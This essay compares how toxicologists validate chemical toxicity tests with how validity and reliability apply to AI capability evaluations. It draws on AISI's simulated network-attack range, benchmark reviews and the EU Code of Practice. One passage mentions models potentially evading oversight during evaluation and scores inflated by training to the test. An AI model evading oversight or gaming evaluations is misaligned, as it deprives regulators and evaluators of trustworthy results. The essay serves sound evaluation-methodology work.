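# Relevance and reliability in toxicity testing compared with validity and reliability in AI capability evaluation

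## What makes a toxicity test valid, and what are the parts of an AI capability evaluation?

Toxicity tests check whether a substance can harm people, animals or the environment. A laboratory exposes rats, water fleas or cultured skin cells to the substance and records what happens. Regulators use the result to decide how a company must label the substance, or whether the company may sell it. A bad test can let a poison onto the market or keep a harmless product off it, so regulators want evidence about the test before they rely on its results. Toxicologists call gathering this evidence validation. They look for relevance (whether the result bears on the harm that matters) and reliability (whether other people get the same result when they repeat the test).

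An AI capability evaluation gives an AI model a set of tasks to find out what it can do. Governments are most concerned with evaluations of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Most of these tests are only a few years old. People ask similar questions about them as about toxicity tests, but take the terms validity and reliability from psychology and education, where researchers have long had to infer abilities they cannot observe from test scores. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI scores need the same treatment. Researchers often present a benchmark result as a direct measurement, but reading it as evidence of a capability is an inference that depends on assumptions, which often go unstated.

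### Validation judges the test, not the chemical

The main international text on validation is the OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance* (2005), or GD 34. The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) is an intergovernmental body whose work includes publishing standard methods for testing chemicals. GD 34 covers the whole test method, which consists of the cells or animals, the dosing, the measurement, and the rule for interpreting the result.

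In a validation study, laboratories use chemicals to evaluate the test itself. In the 2000s, for example, ICCVAM, the US committee that oversees the validation of alternatives to animal tests, began a validation study of a test that uses MCF-7 cells. These human breast-cancer cells multiply in the presence of oestrogen, so laboratories can use them to detect chemicals that act like the hormone. *International harmonization of test method validation* (Harrill, 2025) reports that the committee stopped the study after several years and more than 4 million dollars because different laboratories could not reproduce one another's results. The cause was a difference in procedure that had looked minor.

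The OECD's GD 34 defines reliability as the "reproducibility of results from a test within and among laboratories over time" when all of them follow the same standardised protocol. Relevance is broader. It concerns how closely a test's results are tied to the harm in the species that regulators want to protect, and whether the method is "meaningful and useful" for a stated purpose, given its known limitations. It includes how correctly the method measures or predicts the biological effect of interest, as well as regulatory need and usefulness, so it covers more than one of the kinds of validity that psychologists distinguish.

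A test can be relevant or reliable without being both. If every laboratory gets the same wrong answer, the test is reliable but not relevant. If a test measures the right thing but gives a different reading each week, it is relevant but too unreliable to use.

The OECD's glossary also distinguishes "validated" from "valid". A validated method is one whose validation studies are complete, even if they showed that it performs badly. A valid method is relevant and reliable enough for a specific purpose, so no method is valid "in an absolute sense". Some screening tests, for example, can identify active substances but cannot establish that a substance is inactive. Such a test may work very well for choosing which chemicals to study further but be useless for showing that a chemical is safe.

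The OECD sets out eight principles for judging whether a validation is adequate. They closely follow eight principles that experts agreed on at a 1996 OECD workshop in Solna, Sweden.

1. The developers explain the scientific basis of the test, its regulatory purpose and the need for it.
2. They describe how the thing they measure relates to the harm in question. A correlation can be enough, but the OECD prefers a biological link.
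3. They provide a detailed protocol, including the data analysis, the criteria for interpreting results and the criteria for an acceptable run.
4. They supply data on how far results vary within a laboratory, between laboratories and over time.
5. They demonstrate the method on reference chemicals of the types for which regulators will use it. Enough of these go out under code that the laboratory staff do not know what they are handling.
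6. They compare the results with what toxicologists already know about the species of concern and with existing toxicity data.
7. Ideally, the laboratories follow Good Laboratory Practice, an international set of quality rules for running and recording studies.
8. Experts can review all the supporting data, and the protocol is public and detailed enough for an outside laboratory to produce equivalent results.

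The sixth principle depends on having something to compare the test with. When a new test addresses an effect that nobody has studied before, the OECD accepts that it may be impossible to check the test's predictions rigorously. In that case it asks for an assessment based on all the available information and a periodic review.

These principles use several terms with fixed meanings. Reference chemicals are substances with known effects, ranging from strong to weak to none. The protocol is an unambiguous step-by-step description of the test, including the reagents and the handling of the data. A prediction model is a formula or rule that converts the test's output into a prediction of the toxic effect, with a stated accuracy. The term does not refer to AI models. The applicability domain is the range of substances, mechanisms and responses for which the method works.

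In practice, a method reaches regulators in stages. Its developers optimise it and write down the procedure. At least one other laboratory then tries it in a phase called prevalidation, partly to avoid spending money on large studies of doubtful methods. A larger trial across laboratories follows, then an independent review. Finally, if regulators are satisfied, the OECD adopts the method as a Test Guideline. Harrill puts the average cost of a validation study at $300,000 to $500,000 and notes that some studies of transfer between laboratories have used only two or three laboratories.

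The OECD is revising GD 34. According to ESTIV's *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods*, a conference programme from a European society for in vitro toxicology, the work should finish in 2027 and will give clearer criteria for when a method is ready for validation. Harrill's account of the drafts includes a template for computational methods. This template does not cover AI evaluation, because those methods use software to test chemicals, whereas an AI evaluation tests the software itself.

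### What validation buys

This lets a regulator rely on a test done in another country. The OECD's *Council Acts on Mutual Acceptance of Data* describes a 1981 rule that requires member countries assessing a chemical to accept safety data from a laboratory in another member country if it followed OECD Test Guidelines and Good Laboratory Practice. The rule is legally binding on every member that did not abstain when the Council adopted it. Each government still decides for itself what to permit.

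According to the OECD's *Testing of chemicals*, all 38 members and seven other countries take part in the Mutual Acceptance of Data system, about 1,000 new chemicals come onto the market each year, and the system saves roughly 309 million euros a year by the OECD's estimate. It also spares animals, since nobody has to repeat the same study for each new market. To accept an experiment done in Rotterdam, a regulator in Tokyo needs to know only the method and that the laboratory followed it.

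The mutual acceptance of chemical data is based partly on validation studies and partly on long experience with methods that everyone agreed to use. In GD 34 the OECD acknowledges that many toxicity tests had been in routine use for years before anyone wrote validation criteria, that authorities accept them without formal validation, and that its own Test Guidelines are largely based on such tests. Some of them are now the standard for judging newer methods. AI evaluators have little long-term experience to draw on, so validation matters more for them than it did for toxicologists in 1981.

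### The parts of a capability evaluation

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs an evaluation called "The Last Ones". It is a cyber range, a simulated computer network with weaknesses for an attacker to find. The network imitates a company's, with about 20 machines in four sections, and the attack consists of 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete them all. The AI model works as an agent, choosing and carrying out one action after another. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the agent starts without any login details and has to find vulnerabilities, steal credentials and move from machine to machine.

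The tasks are the 32 steps and the network in which they take place. The order of the steps matters because a real intruder has to chain many actions together, and the range is meant to test whether a model can do so. AISI also gives models isolated exercises that each test one skill.

The harness is the software between the model and the network. It gives the model its instructions and tools and enforces limits. An important limit here is the budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

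Elicitation is evaluators' effort to draw out everything a model can do, through better instructions, better tools, a larger budget or extra training. It is easy to overlook because the final score doesn't clearly show how much of it was done. AISI plots the average number of completed steps against the tokens spent, so readers can see that a score applies to a model at a given token budget. Stopping every attempt at 10 million tokens would have made it a different test.

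The grader decides whether the agent has completed a step. On a range, a program can often do this, for example by checking whether the agent has obtained a particular password. In an evaluation with written answers, a human expert or a second AI model may have to judge them, so the quality of the test depends partly on the quality of the judge.

The scoring rule turns the graded steps into a reported figure. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. The average and the count of full completions come from the same ten attempts but give rather different impressions, so the choice between them is part of the method, as is the number of attempts. AISI ran Mythos Preview ten times at the full budget, but some older models had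 fifteen runs up to 10 million tokens and only five up to 100 million, so their averages at the full budget rest on less evidence.

The last part is the threshold, the score at which somebody would act differently, perhaps by adding safeguards or delaying a release. This part is much less developed in the example. AISI marks named milestones along the attack chain, and finishing the range is a natural reference point, but an average of 22 steps does not by itself establish a level of danger. The trade publication CyberScoop describes the ranges as simulations of attacks on small, undefended networks. Applying the results to a company with a security team requires a further rule, supported by evidence, which is the role a prediction model plays in toxicology.

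Even with such a rule, a capability evaluation would give a regulator only part of the information they want. Toxicologists separate hazard, the potential to cause harm, from risk, which also takes account of exposure. GD 34 is about tests for hazard. "The Last Ones" is also a hazard test, since it concerns what a model could do if an attacker used it. It doesn't address how many attackers will have the model or what they will target.

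### The two side by side

In the table below, the evaluation corresponds to the test method and the AI model to the chemical. The OECD wrote its principles for biology-based tests, although it added in GD 34 that they "may be applicable to other Test Methods". The OECD is very unlikely to have been considering language models in 2005, so this pairing is an interpretation and has to prove useful.

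| In toxicity testing | In AI capability evaluation | In "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| Test method | The whole evaluation: tasks, harness, elicitation, grader and scoring rule | The range, the agent software, the token budget and the step count |
| Test item: a chemical | A particular version of an AI model | Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and others |
| Toxic effect of interest | Dangerous capability of interest | Carrying out a long attack on a company network |
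| Cells or animals under exposure | Tasks and their environment | 32 steps, about 20 machines |
| Choice of dose and exposure time | Elicitation | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt |
| Measurement of the endpoint | Grader and scoring rule | Average steps, number of full completions |
| Protocol | Written instructions for the harness, elicitation, grading and analysis | AISI's own procedure |
| Prediction model | Rule from score to real-world claim, with a threshold | Milestones, but no rule of this kind |
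| Reference chemicals | Reference models of known capability | No agreed set |
| Applicability domain | Kinds of model for which the score means what evaluators take it to mean | An open question |
| Laboratory | Evaluator | AISI |

Some rows of the table match better than others. Dose corresponds only loosely to elicitation, but a toxicologist who doses too low will miss a real effect, just as an evaluator who gives a model too few tokens or poor tools will miss a real capability. In both cases, how much a negative result shows depends on how hard the tester tried to find the effect or capability. Reference chemicals and reference models are closer in principle, but toxicologists can buy their reference chemicals from a supplier and look up decades of data on them. AI evaluation is least developed in the areas covered by the last rows of the table.

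The table also changes what counts as a question about validity. Mythos Preview's completion of the range in 3 of 10 attempts is a finding about a test item, like the finding that a particular solvent irritates skin. AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The security company Irregular has produced similar results with its own hacking challenges, run in collaboration with OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. More measurements like these, however careful, would not establish that either test is valid. That requires finding out whether the scores track the ability to attack real networks, and whether they do so across models of a certain kind, such as general-purpose language models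 working as agents with a command line.

An evaluation method may not need to be revalidated for every new AI model. When a company invents a chemical, a laboratory tests it but does not revalidate the test, provided the chemical falls within the test's applicability domain. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that a finding about one version of a model should not automatically be applied to the next version or to a different setting. Toxicologists would agree, since they do not assume that a new compound is safe because a similar one was. The validity of the method might still carry over, which would save a lot of work because new models arrive every month, but this is much less certain for AI models than for solvents.

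Governments are starting to create demand for evaluations that outsiders can trust. Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois passed a law in July 2026 requiring large AI developers to undergo yearly independent audits of catastrophic risk from 2028, and that California passed one in September that lets the state designate independent verification organisations, which check whether an AI system meets set criteria. A designated organisation would have roughly the same role as a testing laboratory in the chemical system. Kalkar and colleagues point out that applying a method properly does not show that the method can support the claims drawn from it, and they warn that a lucrative evaluation business could be reduced to streamlined checklists without scientific rigour. They cite forensic science, drug testing and the licensing of nuclear reactors as fields that examine the method separately.

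AI has no equivalent arrangement yet. Kalkar and colleagues write that there are no standards or institutions for establishing the validity of evaluation methods, and they want research bodies or measurement institutes to run validation studies and publish shared test materials and protocols. They also propose that, even before this work is done, a verification organisation should disclose when no validated or sufficiently reliable method exists for the question it has to answer.

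## Which kind of validity does toxicological relevance correspond to?

What the OECD calls relevance covers several things that psychologists would treat as separate kinds of validity, each needing its own evidence. Anyone judging the relevance of a toxicity test has to ask whether its results agree with what toxicologists already know, whether the chemicals in the validation study resemble the ones regulators will deal with, whether there is a biological reason to connect the result with the harm, and whether a regulator can use the answer. AI evaluators took their terms from psychology, so someone who calls an evaluation valid could mean any of these kinds.

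The psychologists' list comes from a committee of the American Psychological Association, which worked from 1950 to 1954 on what researchers should investigate before publishing a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, explain the four types it settled on in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Predictive and concurrent validity together make up criterion validity, because both depend on comparing test scores with an outside measure. Content validity concerns whether the test's items are a fair sample of what the tester wants to know about. Construct validity, the committee's main innovation, applies when a tester interprets a score as a measure of something nobody can observe directly.

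### What the OECD counts as relevance

The OECD's glossary lists accuracy, meaning closeness to accepted reference values, as "one aspect of relevance". This aspect corresponds most clearly to criterion validity, which an investigator studies by giving people a test, separately measuring what she cares about, and calculating the correlation. She may not care about the test itself, just as the employer in Cronbach and Meehl's example doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but does care about something that the block score predicts. If the investigator measures the outcome later, she is studying predictive validity. If she takes both measurements at about the same time, perhaps to see whether a multiple-choice spelling test can replace dictation, she is studying concurrent validity. Toxicologists may use either. Under the criteria for regulatory acceptance, a method's developers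 can link it to effects in the target species or to an existing test.

Coverage is harder to match to one kind of validity, because a toxicity test can miss part of the effect, and a validation study can miss part of the range of chemicals. For example, some laboratory tests show whether a chemical binds to the oestrogen receptor, the protein through which the hormone acts, but not whether it activates or blocks the receptor. This is a gap in content validity. The OECD advises involving experts from regulatory authorities in choosing the reference chemicals, to guard against missing part of the range.

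Chemicals, though, correspond to the people who take a psychological test, not to its questions. External validity concerns whether results carry over to other test-takers. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025), a framework for judging claims about AI systems, lists validation on a narrow or unrepresentative population as a risk to external validity. An AI evaluation with too few kinds of task therefore has a content validity problem, while one tested on only three similar models has an external validity problem, even if its tasks are excellent.

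The biological link between test and harm corresponds to construct validity, but more loosely. Both give people a reason to rely on a test in cases they have not checked. One of the OECD's examples is the local lymph node assay, which uses an immune response in mice to predict whether a substance can cause hypersensitivity in people. Toxicologists trust it partly because the response belongs to the same biological process as the allergy. A doctor can see the allergy, so the mechanism explains how one observable event leads to another. Construct validity concerns what a score measures when testers cannot directly observe the thing they want to measure, such as anxiety, reasoning or "cyber capability".

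The remaining part of relevance is usefulness. According to the OECD, a new method should produce data at least as useful for assessing risk as data from existing methods, give comparable or better protection, and be cheap and practical enough that laboratories will use it. An accurate test could fail all of these requirements. None of the committee's four types of validity covers usefulness, but later theorists widened validity to include how people interpret and use a score.

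### Three accounts of construct validity

Psychologists have never agreed on what construct validity requires. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares the three most influential accounts to see which would suit large language models.

The oldest is Cronbach and Meehl's. Their central example is an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. If X is used only to predict sweating, that correlation is all the evidence needed. But if a psychologist claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, someone could reply that it measures academic ambition, and the correlation doesn't show who is right. The psychologist therefore gathers more evidence. X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student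 is, and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. Average scores fall across four groups of people in the order expected from a theory of anxiety, from patients with an anxiety state down to those with a psychopathic personality. X has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which is evidence against the ambition interpretation. Confidence in X depends on how well this whole pattern fits the current theory of anxiety.

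Such a pattern is called a nomological network. In Freiesleben's description, a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs and to things people can observe, and validating a test means checking that its scores relate to other scores as the network predicts. Toxicologists do something similar when they have no adequate reference data for an effect and must weigh all the available information instead. Cronbach and Meehl recommend turning to construct validity in much the same situation, when the tester accepts no criterion or body of content as fully adequate.

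Samuel Messick in 1989, and later Michael Kane, shifted attention from the construct to the argument that leads from a score to a conclusion. Freiesleben explains that, on their account, validating a test means judging whether the evidence and assumptions behind it justify a particular interpretation and use of its scores. Messick's version also covers the ethical consequences of using the scores. This argument-based account is the closest match to the regulatory part of relevance, and to the OECD's position that a method is valid only for a stated purpose. The older account partly contains the same idea, since Cronbach and Meehl wrote, in a passage that Salaudeen and colleagues quote, that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

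Denny Borsboom and two co-authors proposed a simpler account in 2004. A test measures an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test's results. This resembles the mechanistic part of relevance, and toxicologists could probably accept it without much discussion. For example, the property of a corrosive liquid that destroys skin also destroys the layer of cultured skin in the laboratory. Developers can establish agreement with reference data by comparing results, and coverage by choosing their samples well, without relying on any of the three accounts.

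### Is the network the right account for dangerous capabilities?

Freiesleben prefers the network account for language models. He objects to the causal account on the grounds that nobody knows what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning or a moral sense as an inner attribute, as opposed to behaving as if it did. Researchers have found mechanisms inside models for narrow things, such as particular places and objects or the addition of numbers, but nothing comparable for reasoning as a whole. He also objects that the argument account does little to define the construct, since a researcher could build a careful argument from a score to a use and still leave "reasoning" vague.

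He uses reasoning to show how the network would work. Researchers would begin with a theory, and he suggests the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory from human psychology, which arranges mental abilities in three layers: narrow tasks, broad capabilities such as reasoning, and a general factor at the top. They would then build a test for each narrow task, combine the task scores into a reasoning score, and check how scores correlate across many models. Reasoning scores should rise with working memory scores and have little relation to emotional intelligence scores. If a model scored very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, as some studies suggest models do, either the tests or the theory would be wrong. He would usually suspect the tests first, since researchers have only recently begun to validate them carefully.

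This programme is reasonable for studying reasoning, where people disagree about what the word means, but less convincing for the capabilities that worry governments. Kane, as Freiesleben acknowledges, separated observable attributes from theoretical constructs and thought that only the constructs typically need a network. Taking over a company's computer network is close to an observable attribute, because a tester can check whether the agent ended up in control of the machines. Its meaning is hardly in dispute, but there is plenty of room to disagree about whether success in a simulation justifies a conclusion about real companies, and the argument account addresses that kind of question. Freiesleben concedes that his preferred account would benefit from the argument tradition if capabilities become better theorised and attention moves to the legal and ethical implications of scores, as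 it already has for dangerous capabilities.

His objections leave room for a more modest use of the causal account. An evaluator who cannot find hacking ability inside a model can still change one thing at a time and see what happens to the score. AISI's plots of completed steps against tokens used are a simple example. An evaluator could also remove a hint from the instructions, or replace a well-known software flaw with an obscure one, to see whether the model was relying on the hint or on its familiarity with the flaw. Similarly, the OECD advises against validating a skin test mainly on chemicals whose extreme acidity or alkalinity already shows that they will burn, presumably because they reveal little about whether the test can detect anything subtler. These checks do not prove that a capability exists in Borsboom's sense, but they can rule out some rival explanations for a score.

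In practice, psychologists themselves seldom build such a network. Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* reports that few researchers follow the advice to quantify construct validity in this way, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Freiesleben answers that this is easier with AI, because the same model can easily be run through dozens of tests, while it is hard to get the same people to sit that many. But estimating a correlation also requires many test-takers that differ from one another, and AI models may not differ in the right way. If each new generation is better at almost everything, scores for hacking and for writing poetry will rise together, and a researcher could easily mistake general progress for a link between the two. It would be hard to show from such data that a hacking test measures hacking in particular.

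The argument account seems the best starting point for tests of dangerous capabilities. An evaluator needs a network to predict behaviour in untested situations from a general label such as "cyber capability". Freiesleben notes that some theorists regard the three accounts as complementary.

### One claim about hacking, made in two ways

Salaudeen and colleagues start by asking whether the claim someone wants to make concerns a criterion or a construct. A criterion is something an evaluator can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular algebra textbook. A construct is abstract, such as mathematical reasoning. The larger the gap between what the evaluator measured and what the claim is about, the more evidence the claim needs.

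Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. To claim only that a model can answer questions of this kind, an evaluator has to show that the questions cover the subjects properly and that the result holds in the settings where people will rely on it. To claim that the model can answer scientific questions generally, the evaluator also needs evidence that GPQA scores predict performance elsewhere, for example on real graduate exams. Salaudeen and colleagues found no such evidence in the paper that introduced GPQA. To claim that the model can reason, the evaluator also has to rule out memory and specialist knowledge as explanations for the scores, and show that the scores agree with other measures of reasoning. The same score might therefore support the first claim well but give the broader ones hardly any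 support.

Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack on "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. A government might want to conclude from this that the model can break into company networks.

A criterion claim would have to be specific, for example that the model can take over a small company network with no security staff in about three attempts out of ten, given a budget of 100 million tokens. Three kinds of evidence would be relevant to this claim.

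- For content validity, the 32 steps would have to cover the techniques that an attacker needs against such companies. Real companies might depend on cloud services that the range does not include.
- For external validity, success would have to survive the differences between a simulation and a working office, with its real users, broken equipment and out-of-date records.
- For criterion validity, evaluators would need results from real networks. Companies already pay specialists to attack their systems with permission, so several models could attempt both the range and a set of consenting companies, and the evaluators could check whether models that do better on one also do better on the other.

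If range scores predicted the results at real companies, the test would be good enough for this purpose without a theory of hacking, even if researchers still disagreed about whether it measured skill, persistence or familiarity with common software. Salaudeen and colleagues adopt this position from two educational researchers, Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen, who object to treating every kind of validity as part of construct validity.

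As a construct claim, it might be that the model has a high capability for autonomous cyber attack. The evaluator then has to say what the capability consists of, which could be finding vulnerabilities, stealing credentials and moving between machines, all of which the range requires. Structural validity requires that the scores reflect those parts. A chain of steps is poorly suited to this, since an agent that gets stuck on stealing credentials may never get to show how well it moves between machines. AISI's exercises on single skills would help. Convergent validity requires agreement with other measures of the same capability, such as Irregular's hacking challenges. Discriminant validity requires that the score does not mainly reflect something else, such as a general ability to keep working on a long task without losing track. The evaluator still needs evidence on content and external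 validity, and results from real networks would help here too.

The construct claim is much harder to support, but it may be more useful. Cronbach and Meehl point out that a counsellor often has to predict a client's behaviour in situations for which there are no correlations, and so has to rely on a general construct like anxiety. A regulator who wants to know whether a model threatens hospitals or power stations is in the same position if all the trials took place at small companies. The regulator would have to infer a general capability from the range results, and then the danger to hospitals from that capability. Salaudeen and colleagues say that this kind of inference depends on a nomological network, and that AI evaluation does not yet have one.

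They apply the same reasoning to a move from one field to another. High GPQA scores are some evidence of scientific reasoning, but not enough to establish it, and medical diagnosis probably depends on medical reasoning. Anyone using the scores to support a claim about diagnosis therefore has to show how scientific and medical reasoning are related. Evaluations of biological weapons risk often have a similar gap. A model that answers written questions about viruses has shown knowledge, but whether it could guide an inexperienced person through the laboratory work is a separate question.

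They recommend asking for stronger evidence, including independent replication, when a mistaken claim could do serious harm. This is clearly right for the claim that a model is safe, but a high standard of proof for the claim that a model is dangerous could mean that nobody acts until the harm has happened.

### Would a correlation be enough?

The OECD prefers a biological link between a test and a harm but will accept a correlation. It adds that people can have more confidence in a test the closer it comes to measuring the harm itself. Some tests of harm to wildlife are at one extreme because they use the species of interest. Their relevance is built in, so their developers mostly have to show that results are reproducible. Salaudeen and colleagues similarly conclude that an AI evaluation trivially satisfies criterion and construct validity when the thing it measures is the thing claimed.

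For AI evaluations, the closest equivalent of biological relevance is probably resemblance to the harmful activity. A simulated break-in resembles a real one much more closely than a quiz on computer security does. Resemblance is weaker evidence of relevance than a known mechanism, since a simulation can seem realistic and still omit whatever makes real attacks difficult. But evaluators can improve it now, before anyone understands how language models work internally.

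There is also a good case for accepting correlations before anyone can explain them, because useful measurement often begins that way. If AI evaluators had to explain a link before using it, they might never start. Cronbach and Meehl describe how people first judged temperature by touch, then noticed that a column of mercury rose as things felt hotter. The mercury gave steadier readings than the hand and revealed regularities that the hand had missed. Physicists eventually developed a theory that explained why it worked, and by then touch, the original criterion, had become unimportant.

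A correlation needs a criterion to compare the test against, and toxicologists have also had trouble finding one. The OECD says that human data are the most relevant but usually difficult to obtain in good quality. They come from epidemiology, workplace exposure, accidents and poisonings, clinical studies, and volunteers where this is ethical. There is little information on people exposed to chemicals that had no effect on them, so developers cannot work out how often a test gives a false positive. When there are not enough human data, they use animal data. Records of AI misuse probably have a similar bias, since failed attempts leave much less evidence than successful ones. AI evaluators also have no older, accepted test to use instead.

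This affects some capabilities more than others. Evaluators can legally arrange real hacks at companies that agree to take part. They cannot do the same for biological weapons, because the real outcome is what everyone is trying to prevent. They could instead measure, for example, whether people with no training complete harmless laboratory procedures more often with a model's help, but they would then need a further argument to connect those procedures to a weapon.

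Correlations are also easier to break in AI evaluation than in toxicity testing. Training a model to do well on a particular test can raise its score without improving the underlying ability, which Salaudeen and colleagues compare to schools teaching to the test. A correlation that held for earlier models may then fail for newer ones. A mechanism linking the test to the real task, or a close resemblance between them, gives some protection, because training on realistic break-ins probably makes a model better at breaking in.

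Screening tests suggest a compromise, because a toxicologist may rely on a positive result without relying on a negative one. According to the OECD, a positive result can be enough to put a substance in the highest hazard category without further work. AI evaluators could do the same. A positive result on a test that merely correlates with dangerous behaviour would be reason enough to investigate further or add safeguards, but deciding that a model needs no safeguards would require a test more closely linked to the harm. This would also deal with the difficulty over standards of proof, since the stricter standard would apply only to decisions that no safeguards are needed.

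### The European Union's terms for rigour

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) includes official wording on how good an AI evaluation should be. It is for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models that pose what EU law calls systemic risk, broadly those at the frontier of capability. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the Code is voluntary. Developers may show that they comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways. The Commission was due to begin enforcement on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

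The quality standard for evaluations is "high scientific and technical rigour", which the European Commission defines in the glossary as internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Two months earlier, RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) had collected good practices for the same three qualities, drawing on fields including psychology and biology. These qualities do not correspond neatly to the parts of relevance.

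| In toxicity testing | Kind of validity | Account of construct validity it resembles | Nearest term in the Code's glossary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with reference data | Criterion validity | None needed | External validity, in part |
| Coverage of the effect | Content validity | None needed | External validity, through a diverse test environment |
| Coverage of the chemicals | External validity in the psychologists' sense | None needed | No close equivalent |
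| Link between test and harm | Construct validity | Causal; network where reference data are missing | Internal validity, in part |
| Usefulness for a regulatory purpose | Validity of an interpretation and use | Argument | "Appropriate" |
| Reliability, which the OECD keeps separate from relevance | Reliability | None needed | Reproducibility; also internal validity, through repeated runs |

The European Commission defines reproducibility as the ability to get consistent results with the same data, code, techniques and conditions, which is close to reliability in toxicology. A developer can show it by having independent third parties reproduce the results, or by giving the EU's AI Office enough material to reproduce them.

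Internal validity means that results are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting" and free of methodological faults. Among the European Commission's suggestions for showing it, large samples and repeated runs under varied conditions mainly concern reliability. Keeping test questions out of the training data and controlling for confounding variables help establish what a score measures, and so overlap with construct validity. The Commission also lists ways to reduce a model's ability to evade oversight, which have no parallel in toxicology because a chemical cannot detect that it is being tested.

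Of the three, external validity matters most for dangerous capabilities. The European Commission uses the term for evaluations calibrated well enough for their results to stand in for how a model behaves elsewhere. This sounds like criterion validity, and calibration would normally involve comparing results with a known outcome. But the Commission suggests weaker evidence, such as documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real world, and how varied it is. In toxicology, this documentation would meet the duty to state a method's limitations, but the method's developers would still have to compare its results with existing toxicity data. The Commission's list of suggestions is not exhaustive, so an AI developer could also collect real outcomes.

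The glossary has no entry for construct validity, though internal validity may cover part of it. A developer could run a network security test many times with the same result, document its environment carefully, keep the questions secret, and still be measuring how well a model remembers software manuals. There would be little wrong with reporting only the score on that test, but reporting it as a measure of the ability to attack networks would require evidence that none of the three definitions clearly demands.

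The glossary's closest match to the regulatory side of relevance is its definition of "appropriate", which the European Commission takes to mean "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose of systemic risk assessment". An evaluator could argue that this definition requires construct validity, because a test that doesn't measure the risk it is named for is not suitable for assessing that risk. A developer and the AI Office might well disagree about whether the definition requires this.

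## Do AI evaluations measure the capability they name?

The EU's Code does not clearly require developers to show that a test measures the capability it is named after, but some researchers who publish tests try to show this voluntarily. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks (sets of tasks with a scoring rule) and found some evidence or argument for this kind of validity in 53.4% of the papers.

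The reviewers started from 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, most of them between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, then screened out papers that were not about capabilities, introduced no benchmark or needed audio or video. That left 522, which 29 specialists read by hand. A single specialist coded each paper that remained after this reading, recording what the benchmark was meant to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the claims. Two people coded each of 46 randomly chosen papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This agreement is only moderate, so the percentages below are approximate.

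| What Bean and colleagues looked for | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Tasks drawn at random from a defined range, at least in part | 17.1% |
| Tasks taken only from datasets that were easily available | 12.3% |
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Comparison with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
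| Comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |

Most papers define their subject, but 47.8% of the definitions cover concepts that researchers disagree about, such as "harmlessness". The review gives no single figure for how many papers justified their choice of tasks, but it does show how a convenient choice can go wrong. AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A benchmark made of AIME questions would not reveal that language models struggle with arithmetic on large numbers, which is a gap in content validity.

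The figure for statistical tests may matter most to anyone comparing models, because if 84% of benchmarks lack error bars, a reader often cannot tell whether a two-point lead is real.

Bean and colleagues examine GSM8K, a well-known benchmark of school arithmetic word problems. They judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics, despite signs that some models' training data included the questions. They are more doubtful about it as a measure of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and calculation, and nobody measured those skills separately.

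A benchmark can be valid even if its authors never argued that it was, so the review shows how rarely people check validity but doesn't show how often benchmarks are invalid. It also covers only papers from academic conferences, so it largely excludes evaluations that companies and government institutes run themselves, including most tests of dangerous capabilities.

### Do scores agree where they should, and differ where they should?

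If two benchmarks both measure mathematical ability, models that do well on one should do well on the other (convergent validity). Scores on the two should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a geography quiz (discriminant validity). If the mathematics scores predict geography scores as well as they predict each other, the benchmarks may only be measuring a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

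Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested this with data from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public record of results for openly available models. The data cover 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, such as detecting sarcasm and evaluating a logical formula. Scores on two subtasks that both involve looking things up in a list had a correlation of 0.93, which is good convergent evidence. But the average correlation across all pairs of subtasks, including pairs with little in common, was 0.64.

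Much of this correlation comes from model size. Models with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) tend to do better at nearly everything. When Kearns removed the effect of size from each score, the average correlation fell to 0.48.

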